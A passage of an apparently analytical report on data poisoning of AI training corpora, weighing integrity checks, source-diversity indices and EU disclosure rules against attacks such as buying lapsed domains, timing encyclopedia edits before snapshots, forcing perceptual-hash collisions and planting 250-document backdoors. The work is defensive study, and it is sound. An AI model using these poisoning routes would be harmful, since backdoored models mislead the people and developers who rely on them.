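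Krisper would replace grades with estimates of real quantities, using ranges for the uncertain ones. The measurements for the example corpus allow this in some cases. An attacker could plant 250 documents by spending $250 on lapsed domains or by making about 3,850 edits to the encyclopedia. At one minute per edit, the edits would take 64 hours of work, which would have to fit into the single day of the snapshot. The domains are clearly the easier route, and we can conclude this without an expert having to weigh time against money. The developer has no such figures yet for the hub datasets, so a rough grade may be the best available.

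### Testing scores against what happens

None of the three methods comes with evidence that components with worse scores suffer more poisoning. Bitton and colleagues measured whether experts agree, but experts can agree on something false. CORTEX derives its likelihoods from past incidents, so those incidents can't independently test it. Huang and colleagues say that their framework does not predict how often incidents will happen.

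Some researchers avoid a single score for now. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) presents a scanning framework that tests models and data for signs of specific threats, including poisoning, and reports the results by category. The paper describes one overall number as too coarse in many cases. It suggests that users could weight the categories differently, but leaves calibrating those weights to future work.

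The closest available test comes from ordinary software. Zahan and Williams (2025), in *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*, compared OpenSSF Scorecard totals with security outcomes for 146,000 JavaScript packages from the npm registry. Packages with higher totals had fewer known open vulnerabilities and were quicker to update the outside code they relied on. The link held among packages similar in size, age and other respects. The study also measured how quickly packages replaced outside code known to be vulnerable, but only 22,000 had the necessary data, and the apparent benefit of a high score on this measure may have been due to other characteristics of the projects.

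This is encouraging for graded evidence, but an earlier study of 2,422 packages, *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?*, found that higher scores went with more vulnerabilities. Zahan and Williams attribute that result to the small sample and an incomplete count, which left out vulnerabilities in the packages' dependencies. If a change in what researchers count can reverse the result, one successful test isn't enough to validate a score, even in a field with hundreds of thousands of cases.

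Known vulnerabilities are also an imperfect measure of security, since careful projects may find and report more of their own flaws. Similarly, a developer who screens training data for poison will find more of it than one who doesn't, so recorded incidents could rise as safeguards improve.

Data poisoning has too few confirmed cases for a study like the one on npm. Researchers can still test part of a score by checking whether it ranks sources in the same order as measurements of how easily strangers can change them. Graf and colleagues' estimate for planted comments is one such measurement. With similar figures for expired domains, hub uploads and encyclopedia edits, a developer could make this comparison. The test would cover only exposure, because it can't show who will attack or whether an attack would succeed.

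## Integrity: whether the data has been changed

Data has integrity if nobody has changed it without authorisation since a stated reference point. The choice of reference point can determine whether a check is useful. Suppose a stranger adds false claims to a file in the hub datasets on Monday, the hub computes the file's checksum on Tuesday, and the developer downloads the file on Friday. The file was poisoned before the reference point, so it has integrity from Tuesday onwards, and its checksum will match on Friday and at every later check.

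Integrity differs from truth, since an exact copy of a false article is still false. It also differs from quality, which is how useful the data is for training, because a page of spam can stay unchanged for years. Data is authentic if it comes from its stated source, but that source may be dishonest. Provenance, the record of the data's origin and handling, helps a developer decide which changes were legitimate, but the record may be wrong or incomplete.

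Official usage is looser. The NSA and its partner agencies quote a US intelligence lexicon that defines integrity as the degree to which people can trust data because of its provenance, lineage and agreement with business rules. For data in transit, the lexicon defines integrity more narrowly, to mean that nobody has unexpectedly changed the data. A developer can test this narrower property by comparing two copies of a file.

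On the open web, it isn't obvious who can authorise a change. Someone who buys a lapsed domain is entitled to replace its pages. But for training data, whoever compiled the dataset or the developer has to authorise the change, even if the page's owner did nothing wrong.

### How hashes detect changes

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short code of fixed length, called a digest. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits whether the input is a sentence or a film. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) explains that it should be very hard to find two inputs with the same digest, or to work back from a digest to an input. Changing even one comma gives a completely different digest, so anyone who has the original digest can check for changes by computing a new one and comparing the two.

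Comparing cryptographic hashes reveals practically every change to the data, but not whether a change is harmless or hostile. For example, the hashes of a website's photographs all change if the site recompresses them, and a page that displays today's date fails the check every day.

For large collections, developers can arrange digests in a Merkle tree. They hash each document, then hash the digests in pairs, and repeat until a single digest, the root, is left. A tree for the example corpus of 10 million documents has about 24 levels, so a developer who keeps only the root can check any one document using about 24 other digests. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) proposes such a tree for a set of sound recordings and includes each recording's label in its digest. A single flipped label then changes the root, and the training program stops before it loads any data.

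A perceptual hash gives similar codes to images that look alike, so users compare two images by the share of bits that differ between their codes. Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, cite earlier findings that many ordinary edits change less than 10% of the bits, while most pairs of different images differ in more than 30%. For PDQ, Meta's 256-bit hash, less than 10% is at most 25 bits and more than 30% is at least 77. Whoever runs the check has to decide how to treat pairs that fall in between.

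With a perceptual hash, a heavy but harmless crop may register as a new image, and two different images may count as a match. These false matches, called collisions, are usually rare. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) reports collision rates at or near zero for most of the hashes it tested, but 100% for one configuration, which would make that configuration useless for detecting a swapped picture.

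An attacker could also cause a false match on purpose. Carlini and colleagues argue that perceptual hashes wouldn't meaningfully prevent poisoning, because an attacker could adjust a poisoned image until it produces a false match. Madden and colleagues found this harder than earlier research suggested. In tests on 100 images, none of their attacks brought an image's code within 10% of a chosen target. But they allowed only a few thousand attempts per image and little visible distortion. Earlier studies reported success rates of 83% and 100% with at least 600,000 attempts, more distortion and a looser definition of a match. A poisoner who has a copy of the hashing software can make as many attempts as they like, so the earlier results are probably the better guide for published datasets.

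### Measuring integrity

Two ratios belong together in any report on integrity:

integrity coverage = documents with a reference digest ÷ all documents

mismatch rate = documents whose digest has changed ÷ documents checked

Suppose the 4 million documents outside the web crawl have reference digests, and 99.9% of them match. The developer could truthfully report "99.9% verified", but the matching documents make up only 39.96% of the example corpus.

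| Result of the check | Documents | Share of the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3,996,000 | 39.96% |
| Changed | 4,000 | 0.04% |
| No digest to compare | 6,000,000 | 60% |

Coverage is 40% and the mismatch rate is 0.1%. All 30,000 pages on lapsed domains are in the last row, so an attacker could replace every one of them and the reported match rate would still be 99.9%.

The developer could raise coverage to 100% by hashing the 6 million web pages as they arrive. This is worth doing because it would reveal later tampering in the developer's own storage. But these hashes would only reveal changes made after collection, and the stranger could have changed the pages before then. Reporting both figures, such as "100% since collection, 40% since publication", would make this limit clear.

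Missing files complicate the mismatch rate. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) describes a recent download of DataComp, a large public list of images, in which 76.1% of the attempted addresses still returned a file. Only 39.6% yielded a usable image, mainly because many were too small. Dead links need their own figure, because counting them as mismatches would make the data look heavily altered and counting them as matches would be false. Some servers also return an error page in place of a deleted image, and a program that compared only digests would report it as a changed image. *Theia* (2026), which rebuilt part of an image dataset from its list of addresses, had to guard against error pages disguised as images.

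Provenance completeness measures the records:

provenance completeness = documents with every required field filled in ÷ all documents

Completeness depends heavily on which fields are required. If the developer of the example corpus requires an address and a collection date, and 400,000 hub documents have no known address, completeness is 96%. If the developer also requires a named creator, perhaps only the news archive and the encyclopedia qualify, and completeness falls to 30%. Chuvakin (2025), in *Same same but also different*, lists the level of detail among the open questions about AI data, since a record can give only the dataset's name or cover individual items.

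More detailed provenance records help when a developer has to remove data. Xue (2026), in *OriginBlame*, tested a tool that keeps authors' names attached to individual records from 219,555 Wikipedia pages. When provenance is recorded only for the whole dataset, removing an author's work could mean deleting 101 times as much as necessary. The tool reduced this to 1.3 times. It slowed processing by 1.3% to 4.0% with one common data library and by 2.1% to 19.0% with another. It would also help a developer remove everything from a known poisoner. But the tool only passes on the names that a source supplies, and an uploader who fills in every field with false information still scores 100% for completeness.

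When a source publishes regular snapshots, a developer can compare them:

rate of unexplained change = documents changed without an accepted explanation ÷ documents in both snapshots

Suppose 120,000 of the 1 million encyclopedia articles changed between March and June, and moderators had reviewed the edits to all but 600 of them. The rate of unexplained changes is then 0.06% of all articles, and someone could read the 600 articles in a week or two. This rate depends on what counts as an explanation. If any entry in the edit history were enough, the rate would be zero, because every edit has an entry, including malicious ones.

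For systems in use, the NSA and its partners suggest that gradual changes are more likely to indicate natural drift, while abrupt, dramatic changes are more likely to indicate an attack. This rule of thumb would not help with a small backdoor, since 250 documents are only 0.0025% of the example corpus.

Some tools compare snapshots without keeping the old one. Trail of Bits' *Datasig* (2025) reduces a dataset to a fingerprint of 400 numbers. Each number is the lowest value that one hash function gives for any item in the dataset, and the share of numbers that two fingerprints have in common estimates how far the datasets overlap. In a test on handwritten digits, it estimated the overlap between the full training set and half of it at 52.5%, when the true figure was 50%. That is accurate enough to tell which dataset a model was trained on, but far too coarse to detect poisoning. If someone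 swapped 250 documents in the example corpus, the fingerprint would stay the same about 98% of the time.

Labels often have no original version to compare with, so a second opinion has to serve instead:

labeller disagreement = pairs of labels that differ ÷ pairs of labels on the same item

Measuring disagreement requires at least two people to label each item, which VDE's *AI and quality* recommends. Suppose 50 workers label 15,000 items, with two labels per item, and honest workers disagree 10% of the time. If one worker deliberately mislabels 250 items, overall disagreement rises only from 10% to 11.5%, which could easily be due to a difficult batch. But that worker's own disagreement rate, across their 600 labels, rises to 47.5%. The developer should therefore calculate the rate for each worker. Even then, the measure would miss two workers who labelled the same items and agreed on the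 false answers, and it is of little use for questions on which honest people differ.

### The search for real attacks

Carlini and colleagues used comparisons like these to look for poisoning that had already happened. They searched for domains where both the owner and some images had changed since the dataset's release. Either change alone is common, but a poisoner who buys expired domains causes both. The researchers compared images by digest and by visual similarity, and took the date of each domain's last purchase from public ownership records.

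The researchers started with CC3M, a dataset of 3.3 million images, because they had copies of the originals. They examined every domain that hosted more than ten images. When they compared the images by appearance, only one domain met both conditions. A domain squatter had bought it and returned an advertisement for every image request. When they compared digests, they found two more domains, but neither had changed hands. Their registrations had lapsed for a time, and the sites had re-encoded their images.

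Nobody had kept the original files for LAION-400M, so the researchers compared embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise what an image shows. They counted an image as modified if its similarity to the original was below 0.99, where 1 means identical. By April 2022, five months after the release, 175 million of the 408 million images had changed, and 4.1 million of the 5.6 million domains hosted at least one of them. They sampled a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most modified images, and found none that looked malicious. Many still had their original owners, and others were for sale or had hidden ownership records.

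By August the number of modified images had risen by only 8 million, to 183 million. If website owners had been replacing pictures at a steady rate, the increase over those four months should have been much larger. Much of the apparent change by April may therefore have come from differences in how the two sets of images were downloaded and processed, rather than from changes on the websites.

The mismatch rate was a very poor warning of poisoning here. About 43% of LAION-400M had changed, yet the researchers found no attack. In their own experiment, 1,000 poisoned images were enough to influence a model, but adding that many to the 175 million changed images would have raised the rate by only about 0.0002 percentage points. Combining image changes with ownership records worked much better, narrowing CC3M to three domains, few enough for a person to examine. The combination would still miss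 an attacker who had owned the domain from the start, and the LAION-400M sample covered only about one in a thousand of the domains with modified images. The search is good evidence that obvious attacks of this kind were not common in 2022.

### Defences and their costs

Carlini and colleagues proposed that whoever maintains a list of web addresses should publish a SHA-256 digest of the content at each one. The downloader then discards any content whose digest doesn't match. This prevents split-view poisoning as long as the maintainer took the digests before any attack.

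The defence can discard much of a dataset. In 2023, 2.9 million of the CC3M images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the copies from 2018. A developer who enforced the digests would lose the other 1.8 million, almost all of them presumably harmless, and keep a third of the original dataset.

Digests also help only if downloaders check them. Two old face datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, already had digests, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset checked them. LAION-5B had published hashes of the text of each address and caption, but not of the images, so they would not have revealed a swapped image. After the researchers contacted the maintainers, six datasets, including CC3M and LAION-400M, added digests of the images themselves. The researchers also added a checking option to img2dataset, the tool that made about three-quarters of the requests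 they had logged. Three datasets released after the first version of their paper still had no digests.

A maintainer can avoid the problem by storing the images. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) does this, and its maintainers can replace an image with one from a reserve of about 25 million others. They can do this because they understand all the images to be in the public domain. Most datasets of web images include copyrighted pictures, so their maintainers don't have this option.

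Defences against frontrunning change when articles are copied or when the snapshot is released. Copying articles in random order helps, but a more thorough method is to hold the snapshot back and apply any corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. On English Wikipedia, moderators reverted about 50% of the bad edits they eventually caught within five minutes and 90% within a day. Holding the snapshot for a day instead of five minutes would therefore cut the share of these edits left in it from about 50% to 10%.

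A day's delay hardly affects a developer, since training data is often months old. But relying on moderators is a weakness, because an attacker can choose rarely visited articles or languages with few moderators, or make false edits that look reasonable. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the vulnerability, but Carlini and colleagues do not report that Wikipedia adopted either defence.

Neither approach works for a general web crawl. Pages change all the time for good reasons, and nobody has an approved version to compare them with. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting an item only if it appears on many different websites, which would force an attacker to control more of them. For the example corpus, this would discard most of what makes the crawl useful, because it would exclude any fact that only one site reports.

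### Official guidance and signatures

The guidance that the NSA and its partners published in May 2025 adopts most of these defences and adds measures for data that a developer already holds:

| Who | Recommended integrity measures |
|---|---|
| Compilers of lists | Publish a hash of every raw item, collect the items again periodically, and remove or flag any that changed |
| Publishers of snapshots | Randomise the order of copying, or freeze edits until moderators have reviewed them |
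| Developers, on download | Check every hash, discard failures and sign the dataset on arrival |
| Developers, in storage | Keep a signed record of changes that nobody can rewrite, and save each altered item as a new entry |
| Developers, before training | Check the database's certificate, and stop and audit the data if the check fails |

The storage measures are sensible and need few resources. The advice to compilers is harder to follow because they should also verify that changed items are clean. For LAION-400M, viewing each of the 175 million modified images for one second would take five and a half years without a break. In practice, a compiler would have to remove them all or flag them all.

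The agencies recommend that organisations avoid web-crawled data until some form of trust infrastructure exists, unless they have the resources to examine the data. A developer without those resources who followed this advice would drop 60% of the example corpus, and the share would usually be higher for a large language model.

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) covers a wider range of properties in its QUAIDAL catalogue, released as a draft on 1 July 2025. According to Silicon Saxony's *BSI* (2025), the catalogue is mainly for providers of high-risk AI systems and turns the AI Act's abstract requirements, such as relevance and accuracy, into specific measures. It defines ten quality criteria and maps them to 143 metrics and methods, as heise online's *Data quality* reports. BSI counts resistance to manipulation as part of data quality, alongside correctness and completeness.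 It also published the draft in machine-readable form, so developers can build the checks into their own software. But the criteria that heise online names, representativeness and diversity, concern the make-up of a dataset, which 250 well-written false documents would hardly change.

With a digital signature, the publisher signs the data's hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed it and that the data is unchanged. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published a common format for this in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how the format lists the hash of every file in a bundle, with a single signature covering the whole list. The bundle can include datasets, although details such as the sources of training data were to be added later.

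So far the format has mostly been used for models. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports its use on two large model hubs, NVIDIA's NGC and Google's Kaggle, and NVIDIA signs each model version. A talk at the SciPy conference (2025) proposed including datasets in the same manifest, so that users could look up which models had trained on a poisoned dataset.

A signature over whole files is awkward for training, because developers combine data from several publishers and shuffle it. Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, hashes each item as it reaches the graphics processor and adds the hash to a running total for that item's publisher. Shuffling doesn't matter, because addition gives the same total in any order. A publisher who removes 1,000 items can subtract their hashes without hashing the rest again. At the end, the developer compares each total with the publisher's signed one. Sentry checked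 datasets up to 180 times as fast as an ordinary processor could. It relies on publishers being honest and their systems being secure, so it would accept data that someone had poisoned before the publisher signed it.

In the example corpus, three publishers could sign 4 million documents between them, but the owners of the 600,000 websites are unlikely to sign anything. A signed dataset also doesn't prove that a particular model was trained on it. *Training Witnesses* (2026) presents a method for checking samples of the training process, which can provide evidence that a model did or did not use given data. If a popular dataset turned out to be poisoned, a developer could use such evidence to show customers that its model had never trained on that dataset.

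## Diversity: how many independent sources the data has

A developer can measure how many sources the web pages it collects came from and how much the pages differ, even though integrity checks reveal little about the open web. Source diversity is high when the data comes in fairly equal parts from many independent sources. Content diversity is how much the items in a dataset differ, whatever their source. An encyclopedia is a single source with articles on everything from algebra to zoology, so it has low source diversity and high content diversity. A thousand unconnected websites that reprint the same press release have high source diversity and low content diversity.

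Dataset size is also distinct from diversity. *The METRIC-framework for assessing data quality for trustworthy AI in medicine* (2024), a review of earlier research, lists dataset size and variety of data sources separately. It cites 14 articles that discuss size and only one that discusses variety of sources. According to *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (2025), many researchers measure diversity without first sorting items into categories, which makes variety roughly the same as dataset size. *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026) adds that papers on diversity don't always make clear which definition they use.

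### Calculating source diversity

Economists use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) to measure how far a few companies dominate a market. For training data, p is the share that each source supplies:

HHI = p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²

If we count the example corpus's four suppliers as its sources, the index is 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.42. This is also the chance that two documents picked at random come from the same supplier. The index is 1 if everything comes from one source, and it approaches 0 as the number of equally sized sources grows.

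The effective number of sources is the number of equally large sources that would give the same index:

effective number = 1 ÷ HHI

For the four suppliers it is about 2.4, because the web crawl is much larger than the rest. The corpus is therefore as concentrated as one with two or three suppliers of equal size.

Shannon entropy is an alternative to the HHI. It measures how uncertain someone would be about the source of a randomly chosen document:

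H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ)

Raising e to the power H turns the entropy into an effective number as well. For the four suppliers, H is 1.09 and the effective number is 3.0, slightly more than the HHI gives.

The developer's definition of a source makes a much larger difference. Sheh and Geappen's distinction between aggregators, hosts and creators suggests several possible definitions. The table shows three ways to split the web crawl, with each of the other three suppliers counted as one source. The crawled pages are assumed to be stored in equal shares by 20 hosting companies.

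| What counts as a source in the crawl | Number of sources | HHI | Effective number from HHI | Effective number from entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The crawl's operator | 4 | 0.42 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Each hosting company | 23 | 0.078 | 12.8 | 17.9 |
| Each website | 600,003 | 0.06 | 16.7 | 8,700 |

All three rows describe the same 10 million documents, so a developer could get a good figure by counting websites, without changing the data.

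The two effective numbers in the last row differ so much because the indices weight small sources differently. Squaring a tiny share makes it negligible, so all 600,000 websites together add only 0.0000006 to the HHI, while the news archive alone accounts for two-thirds of the total. The figure of 16.7 therefore mostly describes the three large suppliers. Entropy gives small sources more weight, but its effective number of 8,700 is still far below the actual count of 600,003.

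*Measuring the diversity of data and metadata in digital libraries* (2023) shows the same effect in library catalogues. The French national library's data uses 791 different properties to describe its holdings, but their effective number, calculated from entropy, is only 55.5 because a few properties account for most of the use. The paper treats the low weight of rare classes as an advantage because it makes the index less sensitive to sample size. For a developer worried about poisoning, it is a drawback, because a small hostile source would be a rare class and would barely change the index.

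A diversity index is close to meaningless unless it is reported with its unit, meaning what it counts as one source. The right unit depends on which risk the developer is worried about. A fault in the crawler's software could affect all 6 million web pages, so for that risk the source is the crawler's operator. Someone who buys a lapsed domain gets control of ten pages, so for that risk the source is the website.

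### Measuring how much the content differs

The Vendi score applies the entropy formula to content. Reis, Henle and colleagues (2026), in *From Big Data to Fast Data*, name it as one way to measure the diversity of a dataset. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a similarity measure that gives 1 for identical documents and 0 for documents with nothing in common.
2. Put the similarity of every pair among the n documents into an n × n table, and divide each entry by n.
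3. Calculate the table's eigenvalues, a set of numbers that summarise its structure. They add up to 1, so they can play the part of shares.
4. Calculate the entropy H of those shares. The score is e^H.

The result is an effective number of different documents. Two identical documents score 1, and two completely different ones score 2. If their similarity is 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, and the score is about 1.4.

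For the whole example corpus, the table would have 100 trillion entries. Some similarity measures allow a shortcut, but otherwise the developer has to work from a sample. If the corpus contained 250 poisoned documents, a random sample of 10,000 documents would include 0.25 of them on average, and 78% of such samples would include none.

A high diversity score can be a sign of damage, because damaged text can be unusual. Jung, Restat and colleagues (2026) found this in *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics* with a simpler measure, the share of values that occur only once in their column. They deliberately damaged a table of hospital data and recalculated a range of quality metrics. When they misspelled half of the values, the share of unique values rose by 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, because each misspelling created a new value. No other metric they tested improved as the data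 got worse. The gibberish documents in the 250-document experiment would probably raise a Vendi score slightly for the same reason.

### Diversity in the ISO standard

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), whose second part is the standard ISO/IEC 5259-2, treats diversity as a characteristic of its own, apart from balance, representativeness and similarity. Jung and colleagues list its four diversity measures:

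| Measure | Can software calculate it from the data alone? |
|---|---|
| Label richness | Yes |
| Relative label abundance | Yes |
| Component richness | No, it needs expert judgement |
| Category size diversity | No, it needs expert judgement |

Judging by their names, none of these measures counts sources. The nearest entry elsewhere in the standard is source credibility, which concerns how far a source can be trusted and would not show whether one supplier dominates. Software can calculate only two of the diversity measures, and both need labels, which pretraining text lacks. A developer would therefore learn nothing about the example corpus's four suppliers from the standard's automatic diversity measures.

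The standard is about data quality in general, so this is less of an oversight than it may seem. Reis and colleagues, who use its definitions for driving data, want diversity because a model trained on very similar examples performs badly in new situations. For that purpose, recordings of road traffic need to show varied scenes, and it hardly matters if they all come from one car.

Jung and colleagues say that developers rarely use the standard's metrics because it doesn't explain how to implement them. Their software library covers 20 metrics from this standard and an older one, but none for diversity. They check a metric by adding errors to clean data and seeing whether the score falls. This method would suit diversity metrics well. A developer could add 250 harmless marked documents to a copy of the corpus and see whether any diversity index changes.

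### Does diversity protect against poisoning?

The argument that it does has three premises:

1. An attacker controls only a few sources.
2. Each source supplies only a small part of the data.
3. Poison does harm only if it makes up a large share of the data.

If all three premises are true, spreading the data over more sources lowers the risk. A developer can make the second premise true by limiting how much any one source supplies, but the other two depend on the attacker and on the model.

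The assumption that harm requires a large share of the data is the weakest point, at least for backdoors with rare triggers, where a roughly fixed number of documents can be enough. Evidence for this predates the experiments on language models. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) reports that 300 poisoned examples worked equally well in datasets of 50,000 and 3 million images. With only 75, the attack held up in datasets of up to a million images but weakened at two million, so dilution gave some protection when very few examples were poisoned.

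To see how much depends on this premise, suppose the example corpus came from equally large sources, each with a one in 1,000 chance of being hostile, and that all the hostile sources worked together. The table gives the chance that they would supply enough poisoned documents for an attack.

| Number of sources | Documents from each | Chance of success if 250 documents are enough | Chance of success if the attack needs 1% of the corpus |
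|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 100,000 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 63% | About one in 9 million |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | Over 99.99% | Practically zero |

Going from 100 sources to 1,000 makes an attack that needs 1% of the corpus practically impossible, because ten sources would have to be hostile at once. Source diversity is therefore a reasonable defence against someone who wants to make the model worse at everything, since that kind of damage depends on the share of the corpus that is poisoned. But the same change makes a rare-trigger backdoor that needs 250 documents more than six times as likely, because any one hostile source can supply them all.

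If more than 40,000 sources contributed equally, each would supply fewer than 250 documents, so an attacker who had to plant 250 would need more than one source. That helps only if sources are hard to acquire, but lapsed domains are cheap. An attacker may not need to own a source, since some websites let strangers comment.

### When separate sources aren't independent

The formulas all treat different sources as independent, but much of the text on the web is copied. Suppose that two of the ten pages on every crawled website are reprints from one news agency. The agency would then account for 1.2 million documents, or 12% of the corpus. If the developer counted those reprints as one source, the effective number would fall from 16.7 to 13.4. An error or a planted claim in the agency's stories could reach all 600,000 websites through no fault of their owners.

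A reprint with a new headline and a different introduction may survive deduplication. Copying also weakens the test that Carlini and colleagues suggest, which is to trust an item only if it appears on many sites. A false story reprinted by hundreds of sites would pass.

Sites can also have a common owner or serve the same material by agreement. For example, websites with unrelated owners use the anti-crawler tool Poison Fountain to serve text from one generator, though researchers have found few of its documents in Common Crawl so far.

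Political campaigns may be a bigger concern. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that leading chatbots were repeating false claims from the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian websites. Many chatbots search the web while they answer, so a test of their answers can't show whether the claims had entered their training data.

An index wouldn't reveal such a network even if the developer knew who owned the sites. Suppose one organisation runs 1,000 of the 600,000 crawled websites. Treating them as a single source raises the HHI from 0.0600006 to 0.0600016, and the effective number of sources is still 16.7. Yet the network holds 10,000 documents, 40 times as many as the gibberish backdoor needed.

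Twenty-five hostile websites with ten pages each have an even smaller effect. If the attacker buys lapsed domains that are already in the crawl, the shares and the index don't change. If the attacker sets up 25 new sites, the effective number rises by 0.0008, so the corpus becomes very slightly more diverse. Counted by supplier, the effective number falls by 0.00005 because the crawl has grown. Routine variation between two crawls would hide either change.

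### Adding and removing sources

A developer who tries to raise the diversity index can make the corpus more exposed. If the developer adds 1 million unchecked posts from an open forum to the example corpus, the effective number of suppliers rises from 2.4 to 2.8, but anyone with a forum account can now write to the training data.

Removing a source can be similarly misleading. If the developer followed the advice of the NSA and its partners and dropped the web crawl, the remaining shares would be 50%, 25% and 25%. The effective number would rise from 2.4 to 2.7 if counted by supplier, but fall from 16.7 to 2.7 if counted by website. The developer could therefore present the same decision as a gain or a loss of diversity, even though exposure would be lower because 600,000 websites would no longer contribute.

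Diversity could still have some effect that these calculations miss. For example, a model trained on many styles of writing might learn a planted behaviour more or less readily than one trained on a single style. To find out, researchers would need to train models on corpora of the same size, with the same poisoned documents, and vary only the number or variety of clean sources. No such experiment seems to have been published, and the contrastive-learning study varied the amount of data instead. *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-world Scenarios* (2023) suggests, from tests on image classifiers, that more varied poisoned samples make an attack more effective. If so, a successful attack might even increase a dataset's content diversity.

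### What a diversity index is good for

The HHI works well for its original purpose, which is to show dependence on a few large suppliers. Sheh and Geappen explain that standard practice in supply chain security is to look for single points of failure, meaning suppliers that an organisation would struggle to replace. An index of 0.42 by supplier is a fair warning of this. If the crawl's operator makes a mistake, closes down or is hacked, 60% of the example corpus is affected. The developer could respond by keeping its own copies or by comparing the operator's pages with a second crawl.

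The index is also more informative when the developer calculates it for one topic at a time. The rare disease in the example corpus has 500 documents. If 400 of them come from one hub dataset and the other 100 from 100 different websites, the HHI for this topic is 0.64, and the effective number of sources is 1.6. What the model learns about the disease then comes largely from whoever uploaded that dataset, which the index for the whole corpus would not show. A medical developer has good reason to do this calculation, since sources open to strangers supplied more than a quarter of the medical concepts in The Pile.

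Even when measured by topic, a higher effective number of sources isn't always better. If a poisoner adds 1,000 documents about the disease on 100 websites, the number jumps from 1.6 to 13.2. If the developer discovers that the 100 websites have one owner and counts them as one source, it is only 1.9. But the jump is easy to notice, unlike any change in the index for the whole corpus, and would give a developer who tracked the number a reason to ask why a rare disease had suddenly attracted 100 new websites.

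### What the EU's template reveals

Outsiders can calculate an index only if developers disclose their data sources and each source's share. The obvious place to look is the public summary that the AI Act requires. The European Commission mentions that this summary may help companies that build on a model to assess the diversity of the training data, though the Commission's concern is discrimination and the diversity of languages and cultures.

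Under the template, developers list the largest 10% of domain names, ranked by amount of content, for pages their own crawlers collected. Small and medium-sized companies may list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer. The list doesn't include each domain's share of the content, so a reader can't tell whether the first domain supplied a thousand times as much text as the last. It also omits smaller sites, which would probably include any cheap domains used for poisoning. Real crawls contain many sites with far more than ten pages, so a network of ten-page sites would be unlikely to reach the top 10%.

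The rules for the other sources are looser. For the example corpus, a large developer would have to disclose the following:

| Source | Required disclosure |
|---|---|
| Web crawl, if the developer ran it | 60,000 domain names, without shares |
| Web crawl, if it came from Common Crawl | The name of the dataset and a link |
| Licensed news archive | That the developer has licensed text, but not from whom |
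| Encyclopedia snapshot | The name of the dataset and a link |
| Datasets on a public hub | Names and links for large datasets, a general description of the rest |

A public dataset counts as large if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of its type, such as text, that the developer used. If the developer ran the crawl itself, the public data in the example corpus is the encyclopedia and the hub datasets, and the threshold is 60,000 documents (assuming all documents are the same length). If the crawl came from Common Crawl, it is also public data, and the threshold rises to 240,000. The developer would have to name a hub dataset of 100,000 documents in the first case but not in the second, although the training data is identical.

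The news publisher supplies 20% of the corpus and would remain anonymous. The template has only broad ranges for the total amount of text, one of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. Nobody could work out the HHI from a summary like this.

Early compliance was poor. In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for summaries and found four, plus a similar document from Microsoft without the official title (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI, though Anthropic has published at least one since. Microsoft's document scored zero for its section on scraped data. Three of the others got full marks for transparency in that section, but developers lose no marks for skipping questions that don't apply to them. One of the three, Bria AI, reported training only on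 licensed data, and the template asks very little about that kind of data.

The EU's AI Office can now demand more information. It gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a developer that fills in the template correctly still doesn't have to reveal any shares.

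The template also has fields for voluntary comments, where a developer could state the HHI and its unit without naming any suppliers. The largest share always lies between the index and its square root. A customer who read "0.42, counted by supplier" could work out that the largest supplier provides between 42% and 65% of the data, and could ask the developer what would happen if that supplier failed.

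## When a metric is an early signal

A key risk indicator is a quantity that an organisation tracks against a threshold because it should change as risk rises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) calls for AI companies to pair each indicator with a measure of how well their safeguards work. When the indicator reaches its threshold, the safeguards must meet a set standard, and the company should pause if they can't. For a data pipeline, the rule might be that if more than 1% of a source's documents have changed without explanation, someone must review those documents before training starts.

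To give early warning of poisoning, a metric has to meet four conditions:

- It moves before the harm.
- It moves because the risk has risen, and seldom for other reasons.
- It has a threshold, and an owner who is responsible for watching it.
- Someone acts when it crosses the threshold.

The example corpus grows whenever the developer collects more data, so its growth is not a sign of poisoning. The share of hub documents with no known creator is more closely linked to risk, but it serves as an early signal only once someone has decided what share is too high and what to do about it.

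### Leading and lagging indicators

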